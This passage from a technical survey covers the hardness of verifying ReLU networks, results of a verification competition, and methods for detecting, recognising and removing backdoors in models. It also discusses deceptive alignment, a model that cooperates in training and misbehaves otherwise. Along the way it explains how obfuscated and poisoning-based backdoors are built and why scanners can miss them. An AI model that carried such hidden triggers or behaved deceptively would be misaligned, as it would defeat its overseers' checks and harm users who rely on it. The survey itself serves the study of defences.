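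Later results showed that verification is hard even for very simple networks. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved NP-hardness in 2021 for highly restricted networks with few layers. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, for any region X that contains a ball, however small. The difficulty therefore comes from the network and does not require a complicated region.

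A network with one hidden layer can still be checked if it has few inputs. Its m neurons divide a d-dimensional input space into at most about m^d pieces, and the network is linear on each. With five inputs and 50 neurons, there are at most 2.4 million pieces, which a computer can check one by one. Adding layers can make the number of pieces grow exponentially, even with one input. A layer of two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so n such layers can produce a function with 2^n pieces.

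*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four neurons in each layer. It is easy with one neuron per layer, because the output can only rise or only fall and has few pieces. The case of two or three neurons per layer is still open.

Such a network has to decode the truth values of n variables from a single number. Bournez and colleagues write the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Using only these two digits leaves gaps between the valid numbers, where the decoded value can change gradually. The gaps are needed because a ReLU network computes a continuous function. Binary digits would not work because the decoded value would have to jump from "false" to "true" at exactly one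 half.

An input inside a gap encodes no assignment, so the network must not accept it. Bournez and colleagues apply the same small network n times to compute an error that is zero only very close to the 2^n valid numbers. The layers that check the clauses can magnify small differences exponentially, but the repeated structure keeps the error large enough to withstand this. The fourth neuron in each layer carries the error to the end of the network. Limiting a network's width therefore does not by itself make verification tractable.

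### 3-SAT in one hidden layer

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives an encoding of 3-SAT that one can work through by hand. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A term that is a plain variable has value x, and a negated variable has value 1 − x. Each clause gets four hidden neurons:

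- For each of its three terms, a neuron computes ReLU(value − 1/2), which the output layer multiplies by 2/3.
- A fourth neuron computes ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3), which the output layer multiplies by −1.

If every input is 0 or 1, a clause's contribution to the output depends only on how many of its terms are true.

| True terms | Three term neurons | Fourth neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
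| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

The output is therefore a third of the number of true clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 might conceivably do better, but Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the output. Moving a variable a distance δ away from its rounded value costs δ/3 for every term in which it appears. It earns back at most δ/3 per term, and only in clauses that were false after rounding. For a formula with m clauses, of which the best assignment leaves u* false, this gives

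$$\max_x g(x) = \frac{m-u^*}{3}$$

Three variables allow eight different clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3. Setting all three variables to false makes one particular clause false. If we replace that clause with a copy of another, the same assignment satisfies all eight and the maximum rises to 8/3. A verifier that could decide whether the output ever exceeds 5/2 would thus decide whether all eight clauses can be true together. The same holds for any formula with m clauses and a threshold of (m − 1/2)/3, so a fast exact verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly.

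### Adding noise to the weights

A network like this looks contrived, and its difficulty might depend on exact coincidences among its weights. If so, random noise would remove the difficulty, as it does for the simplex method. Soltanalian tested this idea with smoothed analysis, adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, then rounding the results and clipping them to between −2 and 2.

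The main theorem sets σ to 2^(−11), or about 0.0005, for networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. It shows that if an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average for every original network, then NP would lie in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers believe that NP does not lie in BPP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

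The eight-clause example is not enough to prove this. In a large formula, one false clause changes the maximum by only 1/3, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore starts from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The gap between the two cases then also grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

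With 960 clauses, for example, the maximum is 320 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 288 if it is not. A threshold of 304 leaves a margin of 16 on either side. If we add up the largest effect each weight change can have at any input, the total is below 9 on average. This total is a sum of many independent contributions, so it is rarely far from its average. For m clauses, the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem with high probability.

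Soltanalian also showed numerically why the gap has to grow. As the number of eight-clause blocks rose from 1 to 128, the noise that the proof's bound could tolerate stayed near 0.0011 when every block was unsatisfiable, but fell from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one was.

Soltanalian states that the theorem does not predict how long it takes to verify a trained network. The theorem also does not rule out efficient methods for networks with few inputs, a special architecture, few neurons that switch on or off within the region, or wide margins created by training. But it does remove one argument against premise 3, which is that hard-to-verify networks are too fragile to survive the randomness of training. An argument that trained networks are easy to verify must instead rely on what training does to the weights besides adding noise.

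### Uncertain weights

In the smoothed problem, the verifier sees the exact weights after the noise is added. Wurm studied a harder problem in which the weights are known only to within certain ranges, and the verifier must decide whether any combination of input and weights within those ranges gives an unsafe output. This describes chips with imprecise analog components, or memory in which faults can corrupt stored weights.

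The problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. The problem remains complete even if every neuron outputs its weighted sum without applying ReLU. But if the weights are known, such a network is a linear function, and linear programming can verify it in polynomial time.

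The difficulty comes from multiplication. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of unknown weight p and then one of unknown weight q, so the output is pq. If the unsafe outputs are those with pq = 1 and 2q = p, the only positive solution is p = √2, which is irrational. Wurm proves that constraints built from such products and sums can express every problem in the class. The problem is just as hard when the ranges are narrow, even if they shrink in proportion to any fixed power of the network's size.

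The proof works only if the network uses some stored weights in two places. In the example, q has to multiply p and also appear separately, so that the second condition can refer to it. Convolutional networks reuse weights in this way. The complexity is still unknown for networks that use each weight once, and for those with only one uncertain weight.

Many complete verifiers translate the problem into linear constraints combined with on-or-off choices. Wurm's result implies that when the weights are uncertain, no such translation of reasonable size exists unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP. A developer who knows the final weights avoids this problem. But a proof for those weights does not carry over to a fine-tuned version of the model, and a proof covering every version within some range of weights would again have to handle uncertain weights.

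### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A complete verifier always reaches the right answer eventually, but it takes exponential time in the worst case. An incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time but may return "unknown". It replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that allows every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If every output the relaxation allows is below the threshold, then every output of the network is too.

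*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how a relaxation loses precision. A network takes inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each quantity, so it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent and puts their sum between −4 and 4. It therefore cannot confirm the true claim that the sum never exceeds 3.

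Linear relaxation is more accurate because it tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. It loses information only at neurons that can be either on or off within the region. If such a neuron's weighted sum runs from −1/2 to 1/2, the relaxation allows any output between the true output and the straight line joining the true outputs at those two ends. At a weighted sum of 0, where the true output is 0, it allows outputs up to 1/4.

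The unsatisfiable eight-clause network has a true maximum of 7/3, so the claim that its output never exceeds 5/2 is correct. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 8 because it allows every term to be fully true while every fourth neuron stays at zero. The best linear relaxation gives 8/3, a value it allows even where all three inputs are one half and the true output is −4/3. The satisfiable network's true maximum is also 8/3, so a verifier using only this relaxation could not distinguish the two networks.

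Complete verifiers usually close the gap by branch and bound. They split the region, typically by whether a neuron is on or off, and compute a new bound for each part. In the eight-clause network, splitting on whether the first input is above one half still gives a bound of 8/3 in both parts. Splitting on the second input as well gives four parts, each with a bound of 7/3, which completes the proof. For larger formulas, the number of parts can grow exponentially.

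The difficulty therefore depends more directly on how many neurons can switch within the region than on the total number of neurons. One of the competition's benchmarks, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can switch. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify, so the difficulty for current tools depends partly on how the weights represent the function.

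### What verifiers manage in practice

An annual competition gives the best public record of what verifiers can do. Each instance consists of a network, a condition and a time limit. A tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools and places α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and computes bounds for thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

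The same tool won in 2026 against 12 others. According to Ladner and colleagues, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 settled. Two researchers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear relaxation without any splitting. It produced 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner. Part of that difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

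These networks and conditions are typical of the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Condition | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around one sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Acceptable turn advice over ranges of five inputs | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 | 100 seconds |
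| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes on average |

The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general, because participants proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which to include in the main track, and some benchmarks leave out easy cases. Still, the results are evidence against premise 3 for networks of this size, because algorithms with exponential worst-case running times usually finished within minutes.

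Certified training can make a network easier to verify by optimizing it for provable bounds as well as correct answers. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5%. One classifier labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier proved 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the proportion proved fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. With changes of up to 8/255, the standard-width network's accuracy was only 57.2%, and 35.5% of images had a proof. Being free to choose the training method therefore helps, contrary to premise 4, but training for verifiability already reduces accuracy at these sizes.

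A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, another leading tool. To catch such errors, one benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas whose answers are known in advance. Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers run networks with limited precision, so an output very close to the threshold can fall on one side of it in the verifier's calculation and on the other when the network runs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

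### The distance to frontier models

Some open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and at least 13 million times as many as either of the competition's vision transformers. Those transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The benchmark's organisers kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify.

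Memory is an obstacle even before any splitting starts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights took up 4 gigabytes. Computing its bounds took about 27 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but in deeper networks this method had to use interval arithmetic for some of the neurons. With 256 neurons per layer, this changed the bounds by up to 5.6 for a four-layer network and 792 for a six-layer one. A second method divided only the storage of the weights and kept the bounds exact, but it saved less memory.

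The regions are also much smaller than an alignment guarantee would need. A robustness proof covers slight changes to one picture, but not other pictures. The competition does include networks that certify a controller's safety, with conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach, but these networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. A guarantee would have to cover every prompt for a language model and every sequence of steps for an agent. A check for hidden triggers would have to cover every possible trigger as well as every input. Some tools offer a statistical guarantee for networks too large to verify, but it only estimates how often failures occur and can't rule them out.

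A more modest use is to verify a small component that guards a large model. The sentence-classifier benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger system. This resembles the wrapper that Melo and colleagues proposed, with a network in place of the judge function. In the benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier has 128 hidden neurons. Researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot, and found the smallest box that contained all their numerical representations. A proof then covers every point in the box, but it does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box, and the language model that produces the 30 numbers remains unverified.

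## Detecting and removing a hidden trigger

A verifier has to know which inputs to check, but with a backdoor only the attacker knows which inputs matter. Suppose the network that decides whether an agent may delete a file came from an outside supplier, who trained it to allow any deletion if the request contains two odd phrases together. Its owner could attempt five different tasks, which discussions of backdoors often run together:

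- Detection: decide whether the network contains a backdoor at all.
- Elicitation: find one request that sets it off.
- Reconstruction: work out the whole condition, so that one can classify any request.
- Recognition: decide whether a particular request that has just arrived is a trigger.
- Removal: obtain answers free of the attacker's influence, whether or not anyone ever finds the phrases.

Finding one trigger proves that a backdoor exists, but blocking that trigger achieves little, because the attacker can write any number of other requests that contain both phrases. Conversely, an owner who cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor may still be able to recognise triggers or remove the behaviour. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see.

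The ideal target from the first section, knowing that a model contains no backdoor, is a detection task. If recognition or removal is enough for safety, a hardness result about detection does not rule out safety, and premise 5 fails.

### Searching for a trigger in the worst case

Wurm studied triggers that take the form of a patch, a fixed set of input positions such as a small square of pixels. A trigger τ fills the patch with values from a finite alphabet and makes the network N give the attacker's chosen answer whatever the rest of the input contains. The question is whether

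$$\exists\,\tau\ \ \forall x:\quad N(x \text{ with patch } \tau) = \text{chosen answer}$$

Anyone who could quickly detect whether a trigger exists could also find it, by fixing the patch's values one position at a time and repeating the test. Wurm proves that the detection problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above ordinary verification.

The proof builds a network, much like the one in the previous section, that counts the true clauses of a 3-SAT formula, and puts some of the formula's variables in the patch. The network gives the chosen answer unless every clause is true, so a trigger is a setting of the patch variables that makes the formula false whatever values the other variables take. In the four-variable formula from the first section, a patch holding a, b and c has a trigger, because setting a and b to false and c to true makes the clause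 "a or b or not c" false whatever d is. A patch holding only a and b has no trigger, because for each of their four settings, some values of c and d satisfy the formula.

Checking one candidate patch is an ordinary verification problem, the kind robustness tools solve. But a patch of 16 pixels with 256 possible values each has about 3 × 10^38 settings to search. Wurm shows that a polynomial number of queries to a verifier cannot always replace this search unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that further alternations of "some" and "every" stop making problems harder, and most theorists believe this does not happen. Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse search over candidate triggers, with a test similar to verification inside the search. If the theorists are right, Wurm's result implies that no complete method can avoid the outer search in general.

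Many scanners search with gradients, so they must let each patch value vary continuously. Wurm shows that this can produce false alarms. In the network from the proof, a value of one half makes both a variable and its negation count as false, so a patch of such values can force the chosen answer even when no patch of permitted values does. This may help explain why scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard.

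The theorem covers only the worst case, and only triggers that work on every input, so it excludes a trigger that works on 99% of inputs. It does count a patch that happens to work on every input to an honestly trained network as a trigger.

Goldwasser and collaborators proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can produce a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. This is stronger than Wurm's result in one respect, because detection fails on the attacker's typical models, not only on the worst ones. But the result concerns models of a particular design, and UK AISI's research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists as an open problem whether it extends to networks with less special structure.

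### A game for recognising triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set detection aside and study recognition. They define it by a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
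3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on further inputs from D. A class is defendable if some method wins with high probability against every attacker.

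Defence is possible because x* is drawn at random in step 2. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, and D is uniform over a very large set. The attacker commits to f before learning x*, so f almost always outputs 0 at x*, and the attacker can change that output only by switching to the function that outputs 1 there. The defender wins by raising the alarm whenever the output is 1.

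If the attacker knew x* in advance, it could in effect remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. The function f could output 1 at x*, and f* could output 1 at some other random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

For defenders with unlimited computing power, the VC dimension v of the class determines the outcome almost completely. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to vε, or one half if that is larger. The defender's method has three steps:

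1. Label about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, and learn a rule from them.
2. Compare the rule's prediction for the given input with the suspect function's own output.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and raise the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function.

Each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ, so the learned rules mostly reflect f. The method fails with probability about 15vε, which is 1.5% for a VC dimension v of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million. The method works because a function that changes at a random point and almost nowhere else has to be an unusual member of its class, while a rule learned from a sample tends to be a typical one.

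The attacker wins once ε reaches about 1/v, because D can be uniform over v inputs that the functions in F can label in every possible way. The other labels then give no evidence that one has been changed. Rare triggers are therefore easier to recognise in this game than common ones, although the defender needs more samples. The class of networks with a trillion parameters has a VC dimension of at least about a trillion, so the guarantee would require an ε well below one in a trillion and trillions of samples for every vote.

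*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) finds a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension in a related model where the distribution is fixed. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution D, which makes defence harder, but their trigger is random, which makes it easier.

### Efficient defence

In the general method, the learning step takes exponential time and every other step takes polynomial time. If the class is efficiently PAC-learnable, an efficient learning algorithm can replace the exponential step, so the whole defence runs in polynomial time, provided that ε is small enough.

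Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues' defence counts how many bits the tree tests on the given input and flags the input if there are too many.

To see why this works, suppose the trees have 1,000 leaves and the limit is 20 questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf k questions deep with probability 2^(−k), so it goes past the limit less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose x* stayed within the limit in both f and f*. The two trees would then disagree on every input that gives the same answers as x* to the questions x* was asked. There are at most 40 of these questions, so at least one in 2^40 inputs, or about one in a trillion, gives the same answers. If ε is smaller than that, x*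 must go past the limit in at least one tree. It almost certainly does so in f*, because x* was a random input when the attacker chose f.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer instead of learning from its outputs. The defence may be difficult to extend. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, even though each of its gates receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looked for unusual patterns at the gates would miss the trigger unless someone first rewrote the formula.

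It is also unclear how much easier defence can be than learning. A central challenge, according to AISI, is to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees do not settle the question, because efficient algorithms can learn them from queries, and a defender who holds the tree can answer any query.

### What obfuscation rules out

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. The relevant form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two programs of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. Cryptographers constructed it in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

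If such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, then the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues prove that against a suitable attacker, every polynomial-time defender does essentially no better than guessing. In the proof, the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2^n possible inputs. A defender with the same information but unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because the VC dimension of the class is polynomial in n, so vε is tiny.

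This rules out a general recognition method that works efficiently on any circuit, given only its code and the input. It leaves open defences for narrower classes of circuit and defences that use additional information. In the proof, a defender who knew the secret key the attacker used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger. Premise 4, that side information can be dismissed, therefore fails for this construction. AISI also points out that most encryption needs large circuits, and asks whether the hardness results would still hold if a model consisted of a small circuit that calls on simpler heuristics.

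### Removal without detection

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a different attacker, who cannot choose the distribution of inputs or their correct labels but does choose the model and the input x* on which to exploit it. The attacker's model only has to be accurate on average. The defender succeeds if the defender's final answers are accurate on average and nearly the same whatever model the attacker supplied. These answers may still be wrong on some inputs, as an honest model's would be, but the attacker cannot control which.

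The technique comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the correct answers follow the line 3x + 2, and a model answers correctly except near x = 4, where an attacker has made it answer 100. Instead of asking about 4, the defender asks about 1 and 2 and gets 5 and 8. The line through those two points gives the correct answer at x = 4, which is 14.

With many features, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with x*, each distributed on its own like an ordinary input. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of ordinary inputs without spoiling the model's average accuracy, so the model's outputs at both points are probably good. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of features n. Learning a linear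 rule from scratch, by contrast, takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

Randomised smoothing, an established defence against slightly altered inputs, does not give this protection. It averages the model's answers at points close to x*, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

Extrapolating along the line magnifies small errors. With n features, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the right answer on most inputs for the final answer to be within δ. For 100 features, the model's error must be 2,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. If the true labels follow a polynomial of degree k, this factor grows like (nk²)^k, which is about 730 million for 100 features and degree 3, ignoring constants.

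Goldwasser and colleagues give a method for cleaning a whole model at once when its labels are yes-or-no and its inputs are uniformly random bits. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a particular subset of the bits has an even or odd number of ones. The method requires the correct labels to be close to a function whose weights are each either zero or at least τ in size. The defender queries the model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list of parities, so the attacker's choice among such models doesn't affect the result.

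Decision trees of depth at most log₂ n meet this condition with τ = 2/n. The method then runs in polynomial time, although many researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such functions from random examples alone. However, the supplied model must be very accurate, with errors on at most about one input in 360,000 when inputs are 100 bits long.

The guarantee applies only if the supplied model is accurate enough and the correct labels have the required structure. The defender can check the model's accuracy by testing it on labelled samples, but the structure of the labels is an assumption about the world that the defender can test only in some cases.

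Removing a trigger with fewer resources than it takes to train a new model requires some assumption of this kind. When the distribution of inputs can be anything, a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that querying a model gives no real advantage over learning from random examples. And when the correct labels have no pattern, a model's answers on other inputs don't help determine the correct label for x*.

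Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether suitable structure is common in real data. Cleaning a language model this way would require working out the right answer to a prompt from the model's answers to random prompts, and their methods provide no way to do that. Their methods also use only the model's outputs, so methods that use its weights might achieve more.

### Installing a condition through labels

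The obfuscated backdoor in the defence game requires an attacker who can write the function directly. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data (poisoning). *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this restriction greatly affects reconstruction.

Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs from some distribution D, each labelled with V(x), and a training procedure turns S into a model. The labels in S are the only way in which V affects training. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the planted behaviour on x. Installation succeeds if the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the rule

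$$h(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x)$$

is then the output of an efficient learning algorithm for V. The proof takes three steps:

1. The procedure that turns S into h uses V only through the labels, so it is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense.
2. It runs in polynomial time, because both training the model and checking its behaviour do.
3. On a trigger, h is wrong exactly when the model fails to show the planted behaviour. On any other input, h is wrong exactly when the model misfires.

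If a fraction p of the inputs from D are triggers, it follows that

$$\Pr[h(x)\ne V(x)] \le p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_0 \le \max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

Suppose half the inputs are triggers, and a backdoor fails to fire on 10% of them and fires wrongly on 4% of the other inputs. A rule that labels an input a trigger whenever the backdoor fires is then wrong 7% of the time.

A defender with as many labelled examples from D as the attacker can therefore run the same training procedure and obtain a rule as reliable as the attacker's backdoor. If V is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the lemma implies that poisoning cannot install it. Basing the condition on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the key must either appear in the model's input, where the defender can read it, or reach the weights through the labels, where the lemma applies.

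The lemma does not contradict the cryptographic results, because the attackers in those results edit the weights, choose the function or control the randomness of training. It also does not cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs to the secret. Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot tell which of these methods a supplier used.

Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender had equal numbers of labelled examples. The table shows accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 trigger examples. Chance accuracy is 50%.

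| Condition | Attacker's backdoor | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and easy to learn | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret and hard to learn | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three published attacks, averaged over models | 79–90% | 80–88% |

With the hard condition, the models reached 82–87% accuracy on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. The condition was small by cryptographic standards. Kaneko attributes the failure to the limits of gradient-based training on problems of this type, so the experiment does not show that every efficient algorithm would fail.

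### Obtaining labelled triggers

The lemma assumes that the defender has a sample from D in which the triggers are already marked. This assumption is strong because the attacker can make triggers common in D during training even if they almost never occur in ordinary use. If one request in a billion is a trigger, collecting 1,000 triggers from ordinary traffic means screening about a trillion requests, and the defender would also have to notice each time the model misbehaved.

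Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights is not enough to obtain representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to find. Defenders might find them through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or by investigating an incident. A further experiment used an existing scanner to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. The trigger conditions required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, these labels worked as well as correct ones. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

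For poisoned data, elicitation is difficult, but reconstruction is comparatively easy once elicitation succeeds. The scanner's results are encouraging for triggers made of a few fixed strings. They are only weak evidence that scanning would find a trigger such as a writing style or a combination of events, because a scanner might never generate one as a candidate.

### Deception that nobody planted

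Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. According to Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, this is a concern because current training methods improve average behaviour on the training distribution well but give no good guarantee about the worst case. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves. The Alignment Research Center cautions in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the same research, that the results are relevant to deception only to the extent that the analogy is strong.

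The analogy is weakest at the random trigger. In the game, the attacker's method has to work for a trigger drawn at random from D, whereas the cue for deception depends on the architecture and the training data. The cue may also be something that never occurs in training, such as news of an event after training, in which case encountering it is a form of distribution shift.

Defences based on learning have a further weakness if ordinary training produced the deception. The voting method trains new models on the suspect model's outputs and takes the majority answer. Similar training could produce the deception again in the new models, and they might then give the same wrong answer when the trigger appears.

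Kaneko's lemma transfers poorly to deceptive alignment for a different reason. It limits what training on labels can install, but in deceptive alignment nobody labels inputs as triggers. A capable model could base its behaviour on a test it already knows how to carry out, including one that would be hard to learn from labelled examples. The defender also has no attacker's sample to match, and would have to catch the model misbehaving many times to build one.

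Goldwasser and colleagues' removal methods do not require the trigger to be random, because their guarantee covers any x*. The guarantee also applies whether an attacker or an accident of training produced the faulty model. The obstacle to using these methods against deception is their assumption about the correct answers, which nobody has shown to hold for the behaviour of a general-purpose assistant. Wurm's theorem also applies whatever the trigger's origin, but it concerns only the worst case.

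Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer them. The developer has the training data and can watch the whole training process, which may compensate for this obfuscation.

They see more promise in mechanistic defences. A deceptive model must compute internally whether it is still in training, and part of that computation should be active on the trigger and inactive on most training inputs. A monitor that could detect that part would not need a random trigger or a retrained copy of the model. But so far, the main worked example of such a defence is for decision trees, where counting the tree's questions is enough.

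## Reaching agreement, and judging by debate

The owner in the previous section had to examine a suspect network alone. People can also question AI systems and let them argue with each other. Two ideal targets describe how these exchanges should end. In one, people and AI systems talk until their estimates of everything that matters agree. In the other, a person who hears AI systems debate always picks the right answer, even to questions the person could never have solved alone.

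### Counting the messages that agreement takes

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people have the same prior, and their estimates are common knowledge between them, then those estimates must be equal. Scott Aaronson worked out in 2005 how many messages it takes for them to come close to agreeing. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extended the analysis to many objectives and to agents with different priors.

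Nayebi's model has M objectives and N agents, some of them people and some AI systems. For each objective, the world is in one of D states, and a function f gives every state a score from 0 to 1. Each agent has a prior over the states and private information that rules some of them out. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates of f, and update on what they hear. They reach the target if, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

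$$\Pr\big(|E_i[f]-E_k[f]|\le\varepsilon\big)>1-\delta$$

where E_i[f] is agent i's final estimate. The agents in the main results are honest, want to agree, and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least

$$\Omega\big(MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)\ \text{bits, while}\quad O\!\left(MN^2D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)\ \text{messages are always enough.}$$

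A case with one objective and two agents shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose an action's score is (x + y)/2, where x is how much the user wants it and y is how well it would work. Only the user knows x, only the AI system knows y, and each can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A b-bit conversation has at most 2^b possible transcripts, and each leaves a range of possible values for x and another for y. The agents' estimates of the score are guaranteed to be within ε of each other only if the widths of these ranges add up to at most 4ε. With ε = 0.01, each transcript can therefore cover at most 1/2,500 of the possible pairs, so the agents need at least 12 bits. Twelve bits are also enough, because each agent can use six to say which of 50 equal intervals contains its number.

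Computing power does not help here, because neither agent can deduce what only the other knows. The bound would therefore hold even if P = NP.

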